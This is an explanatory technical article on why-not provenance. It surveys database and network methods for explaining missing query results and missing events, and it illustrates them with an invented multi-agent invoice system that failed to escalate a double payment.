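# Why-not provenance: explaining why a distributed automated system did not act

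## What does a why-not question ask, and why is a log not enough to answer it?

In computing, provenance is the record of which inputs and steps produced a result or event. The idea comes from database research, where a user who doubts a figure in a report wants to know which stored rows it came from. *Data Provenance at Internet Scale* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes the general method, which is to link each effect to its direct causes, link those causes to their own, and continue until only basic inputs are left. These links form a tree with the puzzling result at its root. Network researchers have since used the same method to find out why data took the wrong route, or how an attacker got into a system.

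People ask a why-not question when an expected result or event is missing. A user might ask why a query result lacks a row, or an operator might ask why a server received no requests. The answer, called a why-not explanation, describes what blocked the ways the missing result or event could have arisen.

A why-not question is about something that someone expected to happen. Countless other things also fail to happen at any moment, and almost none of them need explaining. Ko and Myers (2004), in *Designing the Whyline*, sorted the questions that programmers asked when their programs failed. Programmers asked "why did" questions when they assumed that something unexpected had happened, and "why didn't" questions when they assumed that something expected had not. They asked "why didn't" only about code that might plausibly have run. One of the paper's examples is a button that does nothing when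 clicked. The button's action may have happened without a visible effect, it may have been impossible because nobody had connected the button to the code, or a condition that should have let it through may have come out false.

### Four agents and invoice 17

Suppose a company uses four agents to handle its suppliers' invoices. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages. The intake agent registers invoices, the payments agent pays them, the reviewer compares payments with orders, and the coordinator assigns work and closes cases. Any of the four can flag a case as suspicious. Ordinary software then escalates the case to a human, unless someone has muted it.

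The company is invented, but its work is plausible. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists invoice capture, duplicate detection, validation and payment as separate functions of an accounts-payable system. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models build agents. One of its tests requires the finished agent to flag supplier invoices that a human should stop and review. According to the benchmark's description, a missed flag is the costly error.

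One week the payments agent pays invoice 17 twice, and nobody escalates. The log for that week contains these entries, among others:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| paid(17, Monday) | The payments agent paid invoice 17 on Monday |
| paid(17, Thursday) | The payments agent paid invoice 17 again on Thursday |
| flag(reviewer, 12) | The reviewer flagged invoice 12 |
| flag(payments, 14) | The payments agent flagged invoice 14 |
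| muted(14) | The coordinator switched off alerts about invoice 14 |

Each entry is a tuple: one row of a table, or one recorded fact about the state of a system. The software that escalates cases follows a single rule, a statement that a fact follows when certain other facts are present or absent:

`escalate(C) :- flag(A,C), not muted(C)`

The rule is written in Datalog, a language for database queries. The conclusion is to the left of `:-` and the conditions are to the right, so the rule means that case C goes to a human if some agent A has flagged C and nobody has muted C. Replacing the variables A and C with a particular agent and a particular invoice gives a derivation, which is one application of the rule. Lee, Köhler and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiently Computing Provenance Graphs for Queries with Negation*, say that a derivation succeeds if every condition is true and fails otherwise.

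With the reviewer as A and invoice 12 as C, the derivation succeeds. The log contains flag(reviewer, 12) and does not contain muted(12), so the software adds the tuple escalate(12) and a human looks at the invoice. Even the explanation of why this happened includes an absence, the missing muted(12). Lee and colleagues point out that a query containing "not" connects why and why-not explanations, because a result may depend on missing facts as well as present ones.

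### Nothing to trace back from

An investigator might ask why the company paid invoice 17 twice and why nobody escalated it. To answer the first question, the investigator can start at the entry paid(17, Thursday) and trace back through earlier entries to the tool call that made the payment, the message that led to the call, and perhaps a second copy of the invoice that the supplier had sent by mistake. The second question can't be answered this way because there is no entry escalate(17) to start from. Tracing back from the second payment doesn't lead to one either, because this company's payment tool does not check for escalations before it pays.

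In *Diagnosing Missing Events in Distributed Systems with Negative Provenance*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2014) contrast two problems a network administrator might face. If a server receives requests that belong to another server, the administrator can trace one back to the last switch it passed, find the faulty forwarding entry there, and then find the line of the control program that created the entry. If the server stops receiving a certain kind of request, there is no request to trace, and the administrator may not even know where the missing requests would normally have come from.

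Wu and colleagues considered comparing the system before and after the trouble began and treating whatever changed as the likely cause, but they rejected this as a general method. A typical system changes in many ways at once, most of them irrelevant, and when a chain of events led to the trouble, the comparison finds only the last event. Invoice 17 has no "before" to compare with, because no escalation existed on Monday that had disappeared by Thursday.

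To find out how common such cases are, Wu and colleagues went through two months of posts, starting on 22 November 2013, on three mailing lists. They chose NANOG-user and Outages for faults and misconfigurations, and floodlight-dev for software bugs. In each post about diagnosing a problem, they classified the initial symptom as positive if something bad had happened, such as an attack or long delays, and as negative if something good had failed to happen, as when a route was missing or a probe got no response. The initial symptom was negative in 15 of 29 diagnostic posts on NANOG-user, 14 of 19 on floodlight-dev and 38 of 46 on Outages.

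That makes 67 of 94, although the total overstates the share of negative posts a little. More than half of them come from Outages, where one would expect people to report that a service has stopped. Without that list the count is 29 of 48, and on NANOG-user a single post decides the majority. Wording must also affect the count, since "we paid twice" and "nobody stopped the second payment" describe the same week at the invented company, but a reader would classify them differently. Perhaps more telling, threads that began with a negative symptom ran longer and more often ended without a clear root cause, and their participants often resorted to guessing. This was part of the case for Y! (pronounced "Why not?"), the system that Wu and colleagues built to trace absences in networks.

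The survey covers networks, but Ko and Myers found a comparable share in programming, where 68% of the questions they recorded were "why didn't" questions. The people asking were using Alice, an educational environment for building animated 3D worlds, and the laboratory study Ko and Myers later repeated had four participants.

The closest count for multi-agent systems, in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. A language model annotated 95 failed runs under a written protocol. Of these, 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer, so the visible symptom was usually something present rather than something missing. But the runs were benchmark tasks, mostly questions with a scored answer, and involved no humans to whom an agent could have escalated anything, so a missed escalation could hardly have been the first complaint.

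Other studies do find many omissions and unnoticed failures. According to *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025), most unmet requirements in software written by agents were ones that the agents had overlooked, finished only in part, or could not reach because of earlier errors. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) collects 22 incidents from an agent system in daily use in which every detector indicated normal operation and someone discovered the failure hours to months later. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, classifies 152 of 695 cases as failures that nobody noticed until they had affected later actions or other people. None of these works counts how often investigations of agents start from something that did not happen, so calling that the usual starting point would be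 a guess.

### "There exists" and "for all"

Take the rule for escalation again, and assume that nothing else at the company can produce an escalation. Then a case goes to a human exactly when there exists an agent who flagged it while nobody had muted it. A case stays with the agents exactly when, for all agents, the flag is missing or someone has muted the case. In symbols, with ∃ for "there exists", ∀ for "for all" and ¬ for "not":

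`escalate(C) ⇔ ∃A [ flag(A,C) and ¬muted(C) ]`

`¬escalate(C) ⇔ ∀A [ ¬flag(A,C) or muted(C) ]`

The second line follows from the first by elementary logic, but it demands far more of the investigator. To explain why invoice 12 reached a human, one successful derivation is enough, and the investigator can stop on finding it. To explain why invoice 17 did not, the investigator has to go through every derivation that could have produced escalate(17) and show that each one failed. With four agents there are four:

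| Agent put in for A | Invoice 14 | Invoice 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | no flag, muted | no flag |
| Payments | muted | no flag |
| Reviewer | no flag, muted | no flag |
| Coordinator | no flag, muted | no flag |

The column for invoice 14 is easier to explain because the tuple muted(14) blocks all four derivations by itself. Since that tuple is a present fact, the investigator can use ordinary provenance to trace why the coordinator muted the case. For invoice 17, no single fact blocks every derivation. The explanation consists of four absences, and the investigator has to ask a separate why-not question about each. Because a flag from any agent would have been enough to bring in a human, one agent's silence does not by itself explain why no human was brought in.

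An explanation must cover every derivation, but it need not list every failed condition within one. The derivation for invoice 14 with the reviewer as A fails because the flag is missing and the case is muted, though either alone would have been enough. Wu and colleagues include only one sufficient reason, preferably the one that takes the fewest further steps to explain. They note that someone who wants to make the missing event happen, rather than diagnose its absence, would need the full list. Lee and colleagues include every failed condition. Two correct tools can therefore give explanations of different lengths for the same absence.

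Lee and colleagues illustrate the contrast with trains among four cities: New York, Washington DC, Chicago and Seattle. Their rule selects pairs of cities where a traveller can get from the first to the second with exactly one change, but not by a direct train. New York to Seattle qualifies, and a change in either Washington or Chicago is enough to show it. Seattle to New York does not qualify. To explain why, their method tries each of the four cities as the place to change, including Seattle and New York themselves, and shows which leg of the journey is missing in each case.

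### Why the list stops at four

The investigator's claims that there are only four derivations to check and that all four failed both rest on the closed-world assumption, which is that whatever is not recorded did not happen or is not true. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) sets out this assumption and gives an example with four teachers, a to d, three students, A to C, and a table whose four rows record who teaches whom. Read strictly, the table does not show who does not teach student B, because it only records who does teach whom. Under the closed-world assumption, teachers c and d do not teach B, since no row links them to B.

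Reiter wanted databases to leave out negative facts because storing them all may well be unfeasible. Four teachers and three students make twelve possible pairs, so the four recorded facts leave eight negative ones, and in larger domains the negative facts far outnumber the positive. A database can omit the negative facts and treat any missing row as false, but Reiter stressed that this works only if the people who keep it know everything about the subject it covers. An airline can meet that condition because its timetable lists all its flights, so if flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse is not in the database, there is no such flight.

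The assumption also limits which values can replace the variables. Lee and colleagues observe that without some limit, the provenance of a missing answer would be infinite. Their method therefore uses only values that occur in the database or the query, and lets the user narrow the choice for each column, so that a ticket price, for example, is never treated as a place to change trains. At the invoice company, the same restriction keeps invoice 12 from being listed as an agent who might have flagged invoice 17.

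A careless choice of values can make the explanation incomplete, however. By default, Lee and colleagues' method takes the possible values for a column from those already in it. The flag table above contains only the reviewer and the payments agent, because the other two agents flagged nothing that week. Using only the values in that table would produce two derivations instead of four and leave out the two agents that raised no flags. The investigator needs a roster of every agent that could have raised a flag, and a log of what agents did may not include them all.

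A missing flag can be similarly misleading. Suppose the reviewer had noticed the second payment and mentioned it in a message to the coordinator, without using the flagging tool. The table would have no row for it, and an investigator who concluded that the reviewer had raised no concern would be wrong. The rule would have failed either way, because the software acts only on flags, but the repair depends on whether nobody noticed the payment or somebody reported it through the wrong channel.

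Even with a full roster and a complete log, the explanation for invoice 17 ends at the four missing flags. Wu and colleagues distinguish derived tuples, which follow from rules, from base tuples, which enter the system from outside. In a network, an investigator can often explain why a forwarding entry is missing, because a control program creates those entries by rules that anyone with the code can read. The flags at the invoice company are base tuples. A language model raises them, and nobody has written down the rule for when it does. To learn what would have produced one of the four missing flags, an investigator would have to run the case again with something changed.

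## How do databases explain a row that is missing from a result?

A database query is a written rule, and anyone who can see the query and its tables can check why a row did or didn't satisfy it. Unlike the flags at the invoice company, the result doesn't depend on a language model's decision. Database researchers use the term "missing answer" for a row that the user expected in a query result but did not find. *Efficiently and Effectively Answering Why-Not Questions based on Provenance Polynomials* (Bidoit, Herschel and Tzompanaki, 2015) sorts the methods for explaining missing answers by what they return. Some methods list changes to the data that would make the row appear, some identify the part of the query that removed it, and others rewrite the query so that the result includes it.

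*Immutably Answering Why-Not Questions for Equivalent Conjunctive Queries* (Bidoit, Herschel and Tzompanaki, 2014) contains an example small enough to try all of these on. The example has a table of planets, with masses in multiples of Earth's, and a table of stars. The SID column holds the number of the star that a planet orbits, and NULL marks an empty field.

| Planet | SID | Mass |
|---|---|---|
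| Kepler78b | NULL | 1.7 |
| Kepler37b | 2 | 0.01 |
| Jupiter | 1 | 317.8 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 |

| SID | Star |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sun |
| 2 | Kepler37 |

The query selects every planet no heavier than Earth, together with its star:

`SELECT planet, star FROM Planets, Stars WHERE mass <= 1 AND Planets.SID = Stars.SID`

The result has two rows, Earth with the Sun and Kepler37b with Kepler37. A developer who knows that Kepler78b orbits some star other than the Sun wonders why it is missing. With tables this small, it is easy to see that the planet is too heavy and that its row doesn't link it to any star.

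### Changing the data

*On the Provenance of Non-Answers to Queries over Extracted Data* (Huang, Chen, Doan and Naughton, 2008) looks for insertions and updates that would produce the missing row. For Kepler78b, one such update would lower the mass to 1 and set the SID to 2.

Explanations of this kind make most sense when the data may be incomplete or wrong, as it often is when a program has extracted it from text. The empty SID is probably a gap in the data, since Kepler78b orbits a star, Kepler-78, that the table lacks. But if the mass of 1.7 is correct, the update replaces a true value with a false one to get the row into the result. Huang and colleagues' method lets users mark columns that it must not change, but if they mark the mass column, no update to the planet's row can get it into the result.

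Artemis, a system for debugging queries, only adds rows. *Explaining Missing Answers to SPJUA Queries* (Herschel and Hernández, 2010) describes how it handles queries that use selection, projection, join, union and aggregation (SPJUA). Artemis first works out which rows would be enough to produce the missing one, using variables for unknown values. For Kepler78b, one is a planet row with that name, a mass m of at most 1 and a star number s. The other is a star row with the same s and any name except the Sun's.

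Artemis then searches for existing rows that fit this pattern. The row for the star Kepler37 fits, so one explanation requires adding only a planet row that points to star 2. Another requires adding both a planet row and a star row. Because m can be any mass up to 1, a single explanation covers infinitely many possible rows.

Finally, a constraint solver, which checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, removes explanations whose conditions conflict. If the table may contain each planet only once, both explanations for Kepler78b fail because the planet already has a row. A method that only adds rows then has no other way to produce the missing answer.

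Even a simple question can have hundreds of explanations of this kind. In an example from Herschel and Hernández, a developer asks why a user named John is missing from a photo-sharing network's list of pictures that match people's interests. The developer also specifies that the picture should come from one of John's friends, so the question involves two missing rows in two different lists. Artemis finds 7 ways to produce one row and 67 ways to produce the other, which gives 469 combinations.

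Many of these would have side-effects. For example, recording two users as friends can also put new pictures on somebody's list. When the developer asks for as few side-effects as possible, the numbers fall to 4 and 13, or 52 combinations, which is still a lot to read for one missing picture. According to Herschel and Hernández, a simple extension of Huang's method would return 9,900 for the same example.

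Comer and Tannen (2026) studied how hard it is to compute the smallest sufficient changes to the data, which they call minimal repairs. If the query stays fixed and only the database grows, a computer can find minimal repairs in polynomial time for any Datalog query that applies "not" only to base tuples. If the query can also grow and may contain recursion (rules that refer to their own results), the worst case takes at least exponential time.

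The escalation rule at the invoice company belongs to the easy class. Invoice 17 has four minimal repairs, each adding one flag from one agent. All four are equally small, so an investigator can't use size to choose between the agents' flags.

### Changing the query

A developer who trusts the data will want to change the query instead. *How to ConQueR Why-Not Questions* (Tran and Chan, 2010) introduced ConQueR, a system that rewrites a query so that its result includes all the missing answers.

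Jupiter, which is also missing from the planet query's result, is easy to add. Raising the mass limit from 1 to 317.8 adds only Jupiter, because Kepler78b still has no star to join with. To include Kepler78b, a rewrite must raise the limit to at least 1.7 and also change or remove the condition that links planets to stars. Removing that condition would pair every planet under the new limit with every star. The result would grow from two rows to six, including Earth with Kepler37 and Kepler78b with the Sun.

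The developer could do less damage with an outer join, which keeps a planet even if no star matches it. Kepler78b would then appear with an empty star field. That may be the best available rewrite, but no change to the query can supply the star the developer expected, because the tables don't contain it.

For this planet, the sensible repair is therefore to add the missing star, link the planet to it, and then decide whether the query's mass limit is too strict. Conseil, a method that Herschel published in 2013, returns explanations that combine problems in the data and the query in this way. It assumes that the data may be incomplete and the query may be faulty, and for each set of changes to the data it lists the parts of the query that would still block the row.

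The investigator of invoice 17 has a similar choice. A change to the data would add a flag, whereas a change to the rule could escalate any invoice that the company has paid on two different days:

`escalate(C) :- paid(C,D1), paid(C,D2), D1 ≠ D2`

This rule would have escalated invoice 17 from the log alone, without anyone flagging it. The investigator can attribute the missing escalation to the missing flag and ask why four agents stayed silent, or to the missing rule and ask why the company relied on their flags. Which question is better depends on what the company had meant the agents and the software to do, which can't be determined from the tables and the rule.

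### Following a row until it disappears

The method in *Why not?* (Chapman and Jagadish, 2009) returns the picky step, which is the operator in the query at which the data needed for the missing answer disappears. It does not suggest changes to the data or the query.

A database runs a query as a tree of operators, with the tables at the bottom and the result at the top. In the planet query, a selection keeps the rows with a mass of at most 1, and a join pairs each planet with its star. The method works through the tree as follows:

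1. Find the compatible tuples, which are the rows in the source tables that contain the values the user asked about. Leave out any row that has already contributed to the result.
2. Follow these rows upwards through the operators. The rows that an operator derives from them are their successors.
3. Look for an operator that has successors in its input but none in its output. The operator at which the last successor disappears is the picky step.

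The compatible tuple here is the planet row for Kepler78b. If the database runs the selection before the join, the selection removes the row because its mass is 1.7, so the picky step is the selection. But the database can also run the join first, because both orders give the same result. The join then removes the row because its empty SID has no match, so the picky step is the join.

The developer's query doesn't specify either order, yet the explanation depends on it, and both explanations are incomplete. If the developer raises the mass limit and runs the query again, Kepler78b is still missing, because it now fails at the join. Bidoit and colleagues compared three methods on both orders:

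| Method | Join first | Selection first |
|---|---|---|
| Chapman and Jagadish | join | selection |
| NedExplain | join | selection and join |
| Conseil | join and selection | selection |

Bidoit, Herschel and Tzompanaki designed NedExplain to overcome shortcomings they found in Chapman and Jagadish's approach. They describe it in *Query-Based Why-Not Provenance with NedExplain*, also from 2014. NedExplain handles queries with aggregation, such as sums and counts, which the older method does not. It also keeps compatible tuples that have already contributed to the result.

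That second change accounts for the extra operator in the table. The developer asked about a star other than the Sun, so the row for the star Kepler37 is also compatible. Chapman and Jagadish's method leaves that row out because it helped produce the result row for Kepler37b. NedExplain follows it as far as the join, where its only partner is Kepler37b, which is not the planet in question, so the join is also picky. When the join runs first, the planet and the star both disappear there, and NedExplain returns only the join.

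The same problem occurs in nested data, where one field of a row can hold a list. Diestelkämper, Lee and colleagues (2021) describe a case in which the missing answer could appear only if the developer corrected both the step that unpacks a list of addresses and a later selection by year.

Tracing also needs an input row to follow. Chapman and Jagadish's method does not cover queries that contain "not", but the same idea works for invoice 14. The payments agent's flag is a compatible tuple, and the condition `not muted(14)` removes it, so that condition is the picky step. Invoice 17 has no flag to follow, so tracing finds no picky step, even though both invoices are absent from the result.

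### Every combination of blocking conditions

Ted, the algorithm that Bidoit and colleagues introduced in *Immutably Answering Why-Not Questions*, does not follow rows through a tree. It takes every combination of source rows that could have formed the missing answer, and tests each combination against every condition in the query. The conditions that a combination fails become a product, and the products for all combinations are added up:

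`explanation = Σ over combinations ( Π of the conditions that the combination fails )`

Jupiter makes a good first example. Let m stand for the mass condition and j for the join condition. A question about Jupiter with any star has two combinations:

| Combination | Mass at most 1 (m) | Same SID (j) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter and the Sun | fails | holds | m |
| Jupiter and Kepler37 | fails | fails | m·j |

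The explanation is the polynomial m + m·j. The developer must repair every condition in a product, but repairing any one term of a sum is enough. The term m therefore shows that changing the mass limit alone can bring Jupiter into the result. Changing both conditions could produce at most two rows, one for each combination.

For Kepler78b, the developer's question excludes the Sun. That leaves one combination, Kepler78b with the star Kepler37, which fails both conditions. The polynomial is m·j, so both repairs are needed. This explanation is complete and doesn't depend on whether the database runs the selection or the join first.

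Each combination corresponds to a derivation in the earlier table of four agents. Like Lee and colleagues' method, Ted lists every condition that a derivation fails. But Ted builds its combinations only from rows that exist. If no row is compatible with the question, the polynomial has no terms and equals zero, so Ted, like tracing, cannot give an explanation when a flag is missing.

Bidoit and colleagues proved that reordering a query's operators never changes its polynomial, but other equivalent rewrites can. Suppose the developer adds a redundant condition that the mass must be at most 2. The query still returns the same result for every possible table, because any planet that satisfies the old limit also satisfies the new one. However, Jupiter now fails two mass conditions instead of one, and both appear in its polynomial.

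### What the methods returned in tests

A query on a database of crimes shows how much the choice of method can matter. The user asks why a witness named Susan does not appear in the result together with a kidnapping. With a, b and c for the three conditions involved, the polynomial that Bidoit and colleagues report is:

`8·a + 952·a·b + 792·a·c + 56,136·a·b·c`

The numbers are counts of combinations, 57,888 in all. Every term contains a, so any repair must change that condition, and the first term shows that changing it alone could produce up to eight of the missing rows. Chapman and Jagadish's method returned only c, but a developer who changed only that condition would still not have found Susan. NedExplain returned a and b but did not indicate that changing a alone was enough.

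In their 2015 report, Bidoit and colleagues compared the methods on 15 such questions about three databases. The databases covered crimes, films and the US Congress, and their tables had between 89 and 9,341 records each. Chapman and Jagadish's method and NedExplain returned the same operators for only three of the questions. For another three, Chapman and Jagadish's method returned nothing.

NedExplain was not always better than Chapman and Jagadish's method. In one example, a man named Hank was missing from the result of a query about crimes in sectors numbered above 99. Chapman and Jagadish's method returned the condition on the sector, and changing that condition alone was enough to include him. NedExplain returned a join, but Hank would still have been missing if only that join were changed.

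Everything that either method returned also appeared in the polynomial, except in two cases where the methods divided the query into operators differently. So the polynomials were more complete, at least for these questions. But Bidoit and colleagues chose the questions and ran their own implementations of all the methods. They also compared only the outputs, and did not measure how many repairs people made or how long the repairs took.

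The first version of Ted was too slow for practical use. It listed every combination, and there can be as many as the product of the sizes of all the tables in the query. It finished on only six of the 15 questions.

Its successor, Ted++, returns the same polynomial without listing the combinations. It counts how many of them pass each condition and calculates the remaining counts by subtraction. Jupiter has two combinations. Neither passes the mass condition and one passes the join condition, so 2 − 1 = 1 combination fails both, and the other fails only the mass condition.

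On a laptop with 4 GB of memory, Ted++ took about as long as NedExplain and was sometimes much faster than Chapman and Jagadish's method. Bidoit and colleagues attribute the older method's slowness to how its implementation stores each row's history, and expect a better implementation to be about as fast as NedExplain. On three of the questions about Congress, NedExplain was faster than Ted++ because all the compatible rows disappeared near the bottom of the tree, so NedExplain could stop early. Ted++ has to consider every set of conditions, and each additional condition roughly doubles the number of sets. Five conditions make 31 sets, and twenty make more than a million. The explanation can also become so long that it is hard to read.

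The coefficients are harder to interpret than they look. One test query paired people with the same hair but different names, where one of the two had a name alphabetically before "B". The user asked why a woman named Audrey was missing. In the polynomial, 20 combinations failed only the alphabet condition, 8 only the hair condition, and 4 only the condition that the names differ.

Bidoit and colleagues reason that a developer with no other preference should change the alphabet condition, because its coefficient gives the best chance of getting Audrey into the result. At the end of the report, however, they suggest ranking rewritten queries partly by how small their coefficients are, to limit side-effects, so a large coefficient also counts against a repair. The coefficient shows how many combinations a condition blocks, but not whether the condition is mistaken or correctly excludes them.

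### When a language model receives the explanation

A recent system passes why-not explanations to a language model. In *SPARTA*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) needed thousands of database queries for a benchmark that tests how well AI systems answer questions about text and tables. One language model wrote the queries, and a second turned each query into a question in plain English. Every question needed an answer, so no query could return an empty result, but queries that the first model wrote in a single attempt often did.

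Park and colleagues therefore had the model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, build each complex query in stages, and ran the query after every stage. If the result is empty, a program starts a repair:

1. It removes conditions, starting with the latest, until the query returns some rows.
2. It picks one of those rows as a sample.
3. It runs a why-not tool to find out which condition blocks the sample row, and gives the tool's report to the model with the instruction to rewrite only that part of the query.

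In one example from a basketball database, the blocking condition required a salary above 800,000. After receiving the report, the model lowered the limit to 600,000, and the query returned a result.

This combines the picky step with a rewritten query. The tool finds the condition, and the model determines how to change it. Unlike the older methods, it doesn't need a user who expected a particular row. The program uses whichever row it sampled, so a different sample could have led to a different salary limit.

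That is acceptable for a benchmark, where any sensible query with an answer will do. An analyst who wanted to know which players earned more than 800,000 would be worse off, because "none" may have been the correct answer and the repair replaces it with the answer to another question. The tool's report covers only the query, so it identifies the salary condition as the obstacle but does not explain why the model chose 800,000.

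## Why do explanations of absence grow so large, and how can they be cut down?

Tracing and Ted both start from rows that exist, so neither can explain a missing escalation when nobody has raised a flag. To explain invoice 17, a method has to work directly with absent facts, usually by reversing the question.

Suppose the company also keeps a list of the invoices that stay with the agents:

`kept(C) :- invoice(C), not escalate(C)`

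An invoice is on this list, which database researchers call the complement, exactly when it is missing from the list of escalated invoices. Asking why invoice 17 is missing from the escalated list is therefore the same as asking why it is on the complement. A provenance model that can explain the results of queries containing "not" can also answer why-not questions. Köhler, Ludäscher and Zinn (2013) proposed such a model in *First-Order Provenance Games*, when the standard models worked well for queries without "not" but were hard to extend to queries with it.

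Comer and Tannen point out that removing a wrong row from a query's result is the same problem as adding a missing row to the complement's. The two questions can still differ in difficulty for the same query. For some queries in the easy class for minimal repairs, finding the smallest change that removes a wrong row is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Taking the complement replaces "there exists" with "for all", which often produces a query outside that class.

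### An argument between two players

In a provenance game, two players argue about whether a fact holds. They move in turn, and a player who cannot move loses. If Player 1 claims that the software escalated invoice 14, the game can go like this:

1. Player 1 chooses an agent to put into the escalation rule, here the payments agent, and claims that both conditions of the rule hold.
2. Player 2 attacks one of the conditions, `not muted(14)`.
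3. Player 1 defends it by claiming that muted(14) is not in the log.
4. Player 2 points to the entry muted(14). Player 1 has no reply and loses.

Attacking the other condition would have been a mistake for Player 2, because the payments agent did flag invoice 14 and Player 1 could have pointed to the entry. Köhler and colleagues leave such bad moves out of the explanation, so for this derivation it includes only the muting, the condition that failed.

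In a game about invoice 17, Player 1 can choose any of the four agents. Each time, Player 2 attacks the flag, and Player 1 has no entry to point to. All four choices lose, so none is worse than the others and the explanation has to include them all. If the invoice had reached a human, at least one choice would have won, and the explanation would have included only the winning ones. The game reproduces the difference between "there exists" and "for all".

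A program can find the good moves by working backwards. A position without moves is lost for the player whose turn it is. A position is won if some move from it leads to a lost position, and lost if every move leads to a won one. A single rule is enough to express this:

`win(X) :- move(X,Y), not win(Y)`

Games can go round in circles and end in a draw. Köhler and colleagues show that this can't happen if no rule in the query refers back to its own result, so the presence or absence of every fact in such a query has a definite explanation. For queries without "not", they also prove that the game contains all the information in the most detailed standard model of why a row is present.

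### Graphs of failed rules

Köhler and colleagues' method builds the complete game, with positions for every fact that exists or could have existed, and then solves it. In *PUG* (Provenance Unification through Graphs), Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic (2018) describe a system that computes only the part relevant to a question.

PUG first puts the constants from the question into the query's rules, so that it doesn't process invoice 12 when the question is about invoice 17. It then works out which parts of the explanation need successful derivations, failed ones or both. Next it generates extra rules that record every relevant derivation, with a true or false value for each condition. Finally it translates these rules into SQL, the standard database query language, and keeps only the derivations connected to the question.

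The result is a graph with nodes for facts, rules and conditions. It links a missing fact to every derivation that failed to produce it, and links each failed derivation only to the conditions that failed. In the train example, the graph omits the condition that no direct train runs from Seattle to New York, because that condition is met.

Derivations can also share nodes. All four derivations for invoice 14 would link to a single node for muted(14), so a reader could see what they have in common. Lee and colleagues prove that their graphs and the provenance games are equivalent, meaning that a program can convert either into the other without losing information.

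Logic programming, where a program is a set of rules and running it means searching for a proof, has its own why-not provenance. According to Lee and colleagues, an earlier method from that field marks present facts with one set of variables and absent facts with another. Unlike PUG, it also handles recursive rules.

### The values that count as candidates

The length of the explanation also depends on which values may replace the variables, as the choice between the flag table and the full roster showed for invoice 17. Without any restriction, any of the seven values in the earlier log entries could replace the agent variable, including values that are not agents, such as Monday and the number 14. Then escalate(17) has seven failed derivations, including one that fails because Monday did not flag the invoice.

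In PUG, the user prevents this by writing a small query for each column that selects the permitted values. The effects of too few values are harder to notice. Köhler and colleagues give an example in which a result holds only if the table E has no row starting with a. The only value in their database is a, so the explanation lists the absence of E(a,a) but not of E(a,b), although adding E(a,b) would also remove the result.

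### No shared rooms in Queen Anne

Even with sensible values for every column, the numbers soon get out of hand. Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic (2020), in *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance*, imagine an analyst at Airbnb, a company that lets people rent out rooms. A customer has complained that there were no shared rooms in Queen Anne, a part of Seattle, on 9 November 2016. The analyst has six listings to look at, shown here with the dates and prices from a second table:

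| Id | Name | Property | Room | Area | Neighbourhood | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8403 | central place | apartment | shared | Queen Anne | east | |
| 9211 | plum | apartment | entire | Ballard | adams | 9 Nov, $130 |
| 2445 | cozy homebase | house | private | Queen Anne | west | 9 Nov, $45 |
| 8575 | near SpaceNeedle | apartment | shared | Queen Anne | lower | |
| 4947 | seattle couch | condo | shared | downtown | first hill | 10 Nov, $40 |
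| 2332 | modern view | house | entire | Queen Anne | west | 9 Nov, $350 |

The analyst's query returns the name N and room type R of every listing in Queen Anne that was available on the day:

`result(N,R) :- listing(I,N,T,R,queen anne,E), availability(I,2016-11-09,P)`

The result contains a private room and an entire house, but no shared room. Anyone reading the table can see that this is because neither of Queen Anne's two shared rooms was available.

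A method that lists all derivations gives a much longer answer. The question fixes the room type and leaves five variables open. There are 6 ids, 6 names, 3 property types, 5 neighbourhoods and 4 prices, which make 6 · 6 · 3 · 5 · 4 = 2,160 failed derivations. In general, if each of n open variables can take d values, there are dⁿ derivations. For the same question, the full Seattle dataset has about 15 trillion derivations, and checking them at a million per second would take almost six months.

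Most of these derivations involve listings that don't exist. One combines the id 8403 with the name "plum", the property type "house" and the neighbourhood "first hill". Only eight of the 2,160 involve a real shared room in Queen Anne: the two listings at each of the four prices. The user can restrict the values of each column separately, but that doesn't help here because the values are unreasonable only in combination.

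Ted would avoid this problem because it combines only rows that exist. Three shared listings and four availability rows make just 12 combinations. But Ted explains a missing row by the conditions that block it, and 11 of the 12 combinations fail the condition that an availability row must belong to the listing it is paired with. No one would want to change that condition. The analyst needs to know that two rows are missing from the availability table, but Ted's explanations can't include that.

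### All the derivations or just one

Lee and colleagues divide the methods that use facts to explain absences into two groups. Huang's method, Artemis and PUG consider all derivations, while Y!, the network system, follows only one failed derivation or part of it.

A single derivation is quick to compute and easy to read. The analyst might learn from it that listing 8403 was not available for $130 on 9 November. That is true, but the listing might have been available at another price, and the customer might have been able to book a different listing. Lee and colleagues remark that the analyst's manager is unlikely to accept such an explanation. For invoice 17, a single derivation would identify only one of the four silent agents.

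A complete list has no such gaps, but it takes time to compute and then to read. Four derivations are easy to list and read. With 2,160, the investigator still has to find the eight that matter, and 15 trillion are too many to list at all.

### Patterns instead of lists

Lee and colleagues summarise the derivations with patterns. A pattern is a derivation with placeholders for some of the values, and it records which conditions hold and which fail. One pattern for the analyst's question covers every apartment with a shared room in Queen Anne for which the listing exists but the availability is missing, whatever the apartment's name, id, neighbourhood or price. It replaces the eight derivations about real rooms.

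PUG can't compute all the derivations and then summarise them, because there are too many. It works from a random sample instead:

1. **Draw the sample.** PUG picks a random value for each open variable and joins the values into derivations. It discards any derivation whose row is already in the query's result. Few derivations are lost in this way, since missing rows normally far outnumber existing ones, and PUG draws some extra to make up for them.
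2. **Check the conditions.** It looks up in the tables which conditions of each derivation hold.
3. **Generate patterns.** It compares pairs of derivations in which the same conditions fail, keeps the values they share and puts placeholders everywhere else. A derivation for listing 8403 at $130 and another for listing 8575 at $45 share only the property type and the room type, so together they give the pattern for shared apartments.
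4. **Estimate the coverage.** The share of the sample that matches a pattern serves as an estimate of the share of all failed derivations.
5. **Choose the summary.** PUG searches for the set of patterns with the best score, up to a maximum number that the user sets.

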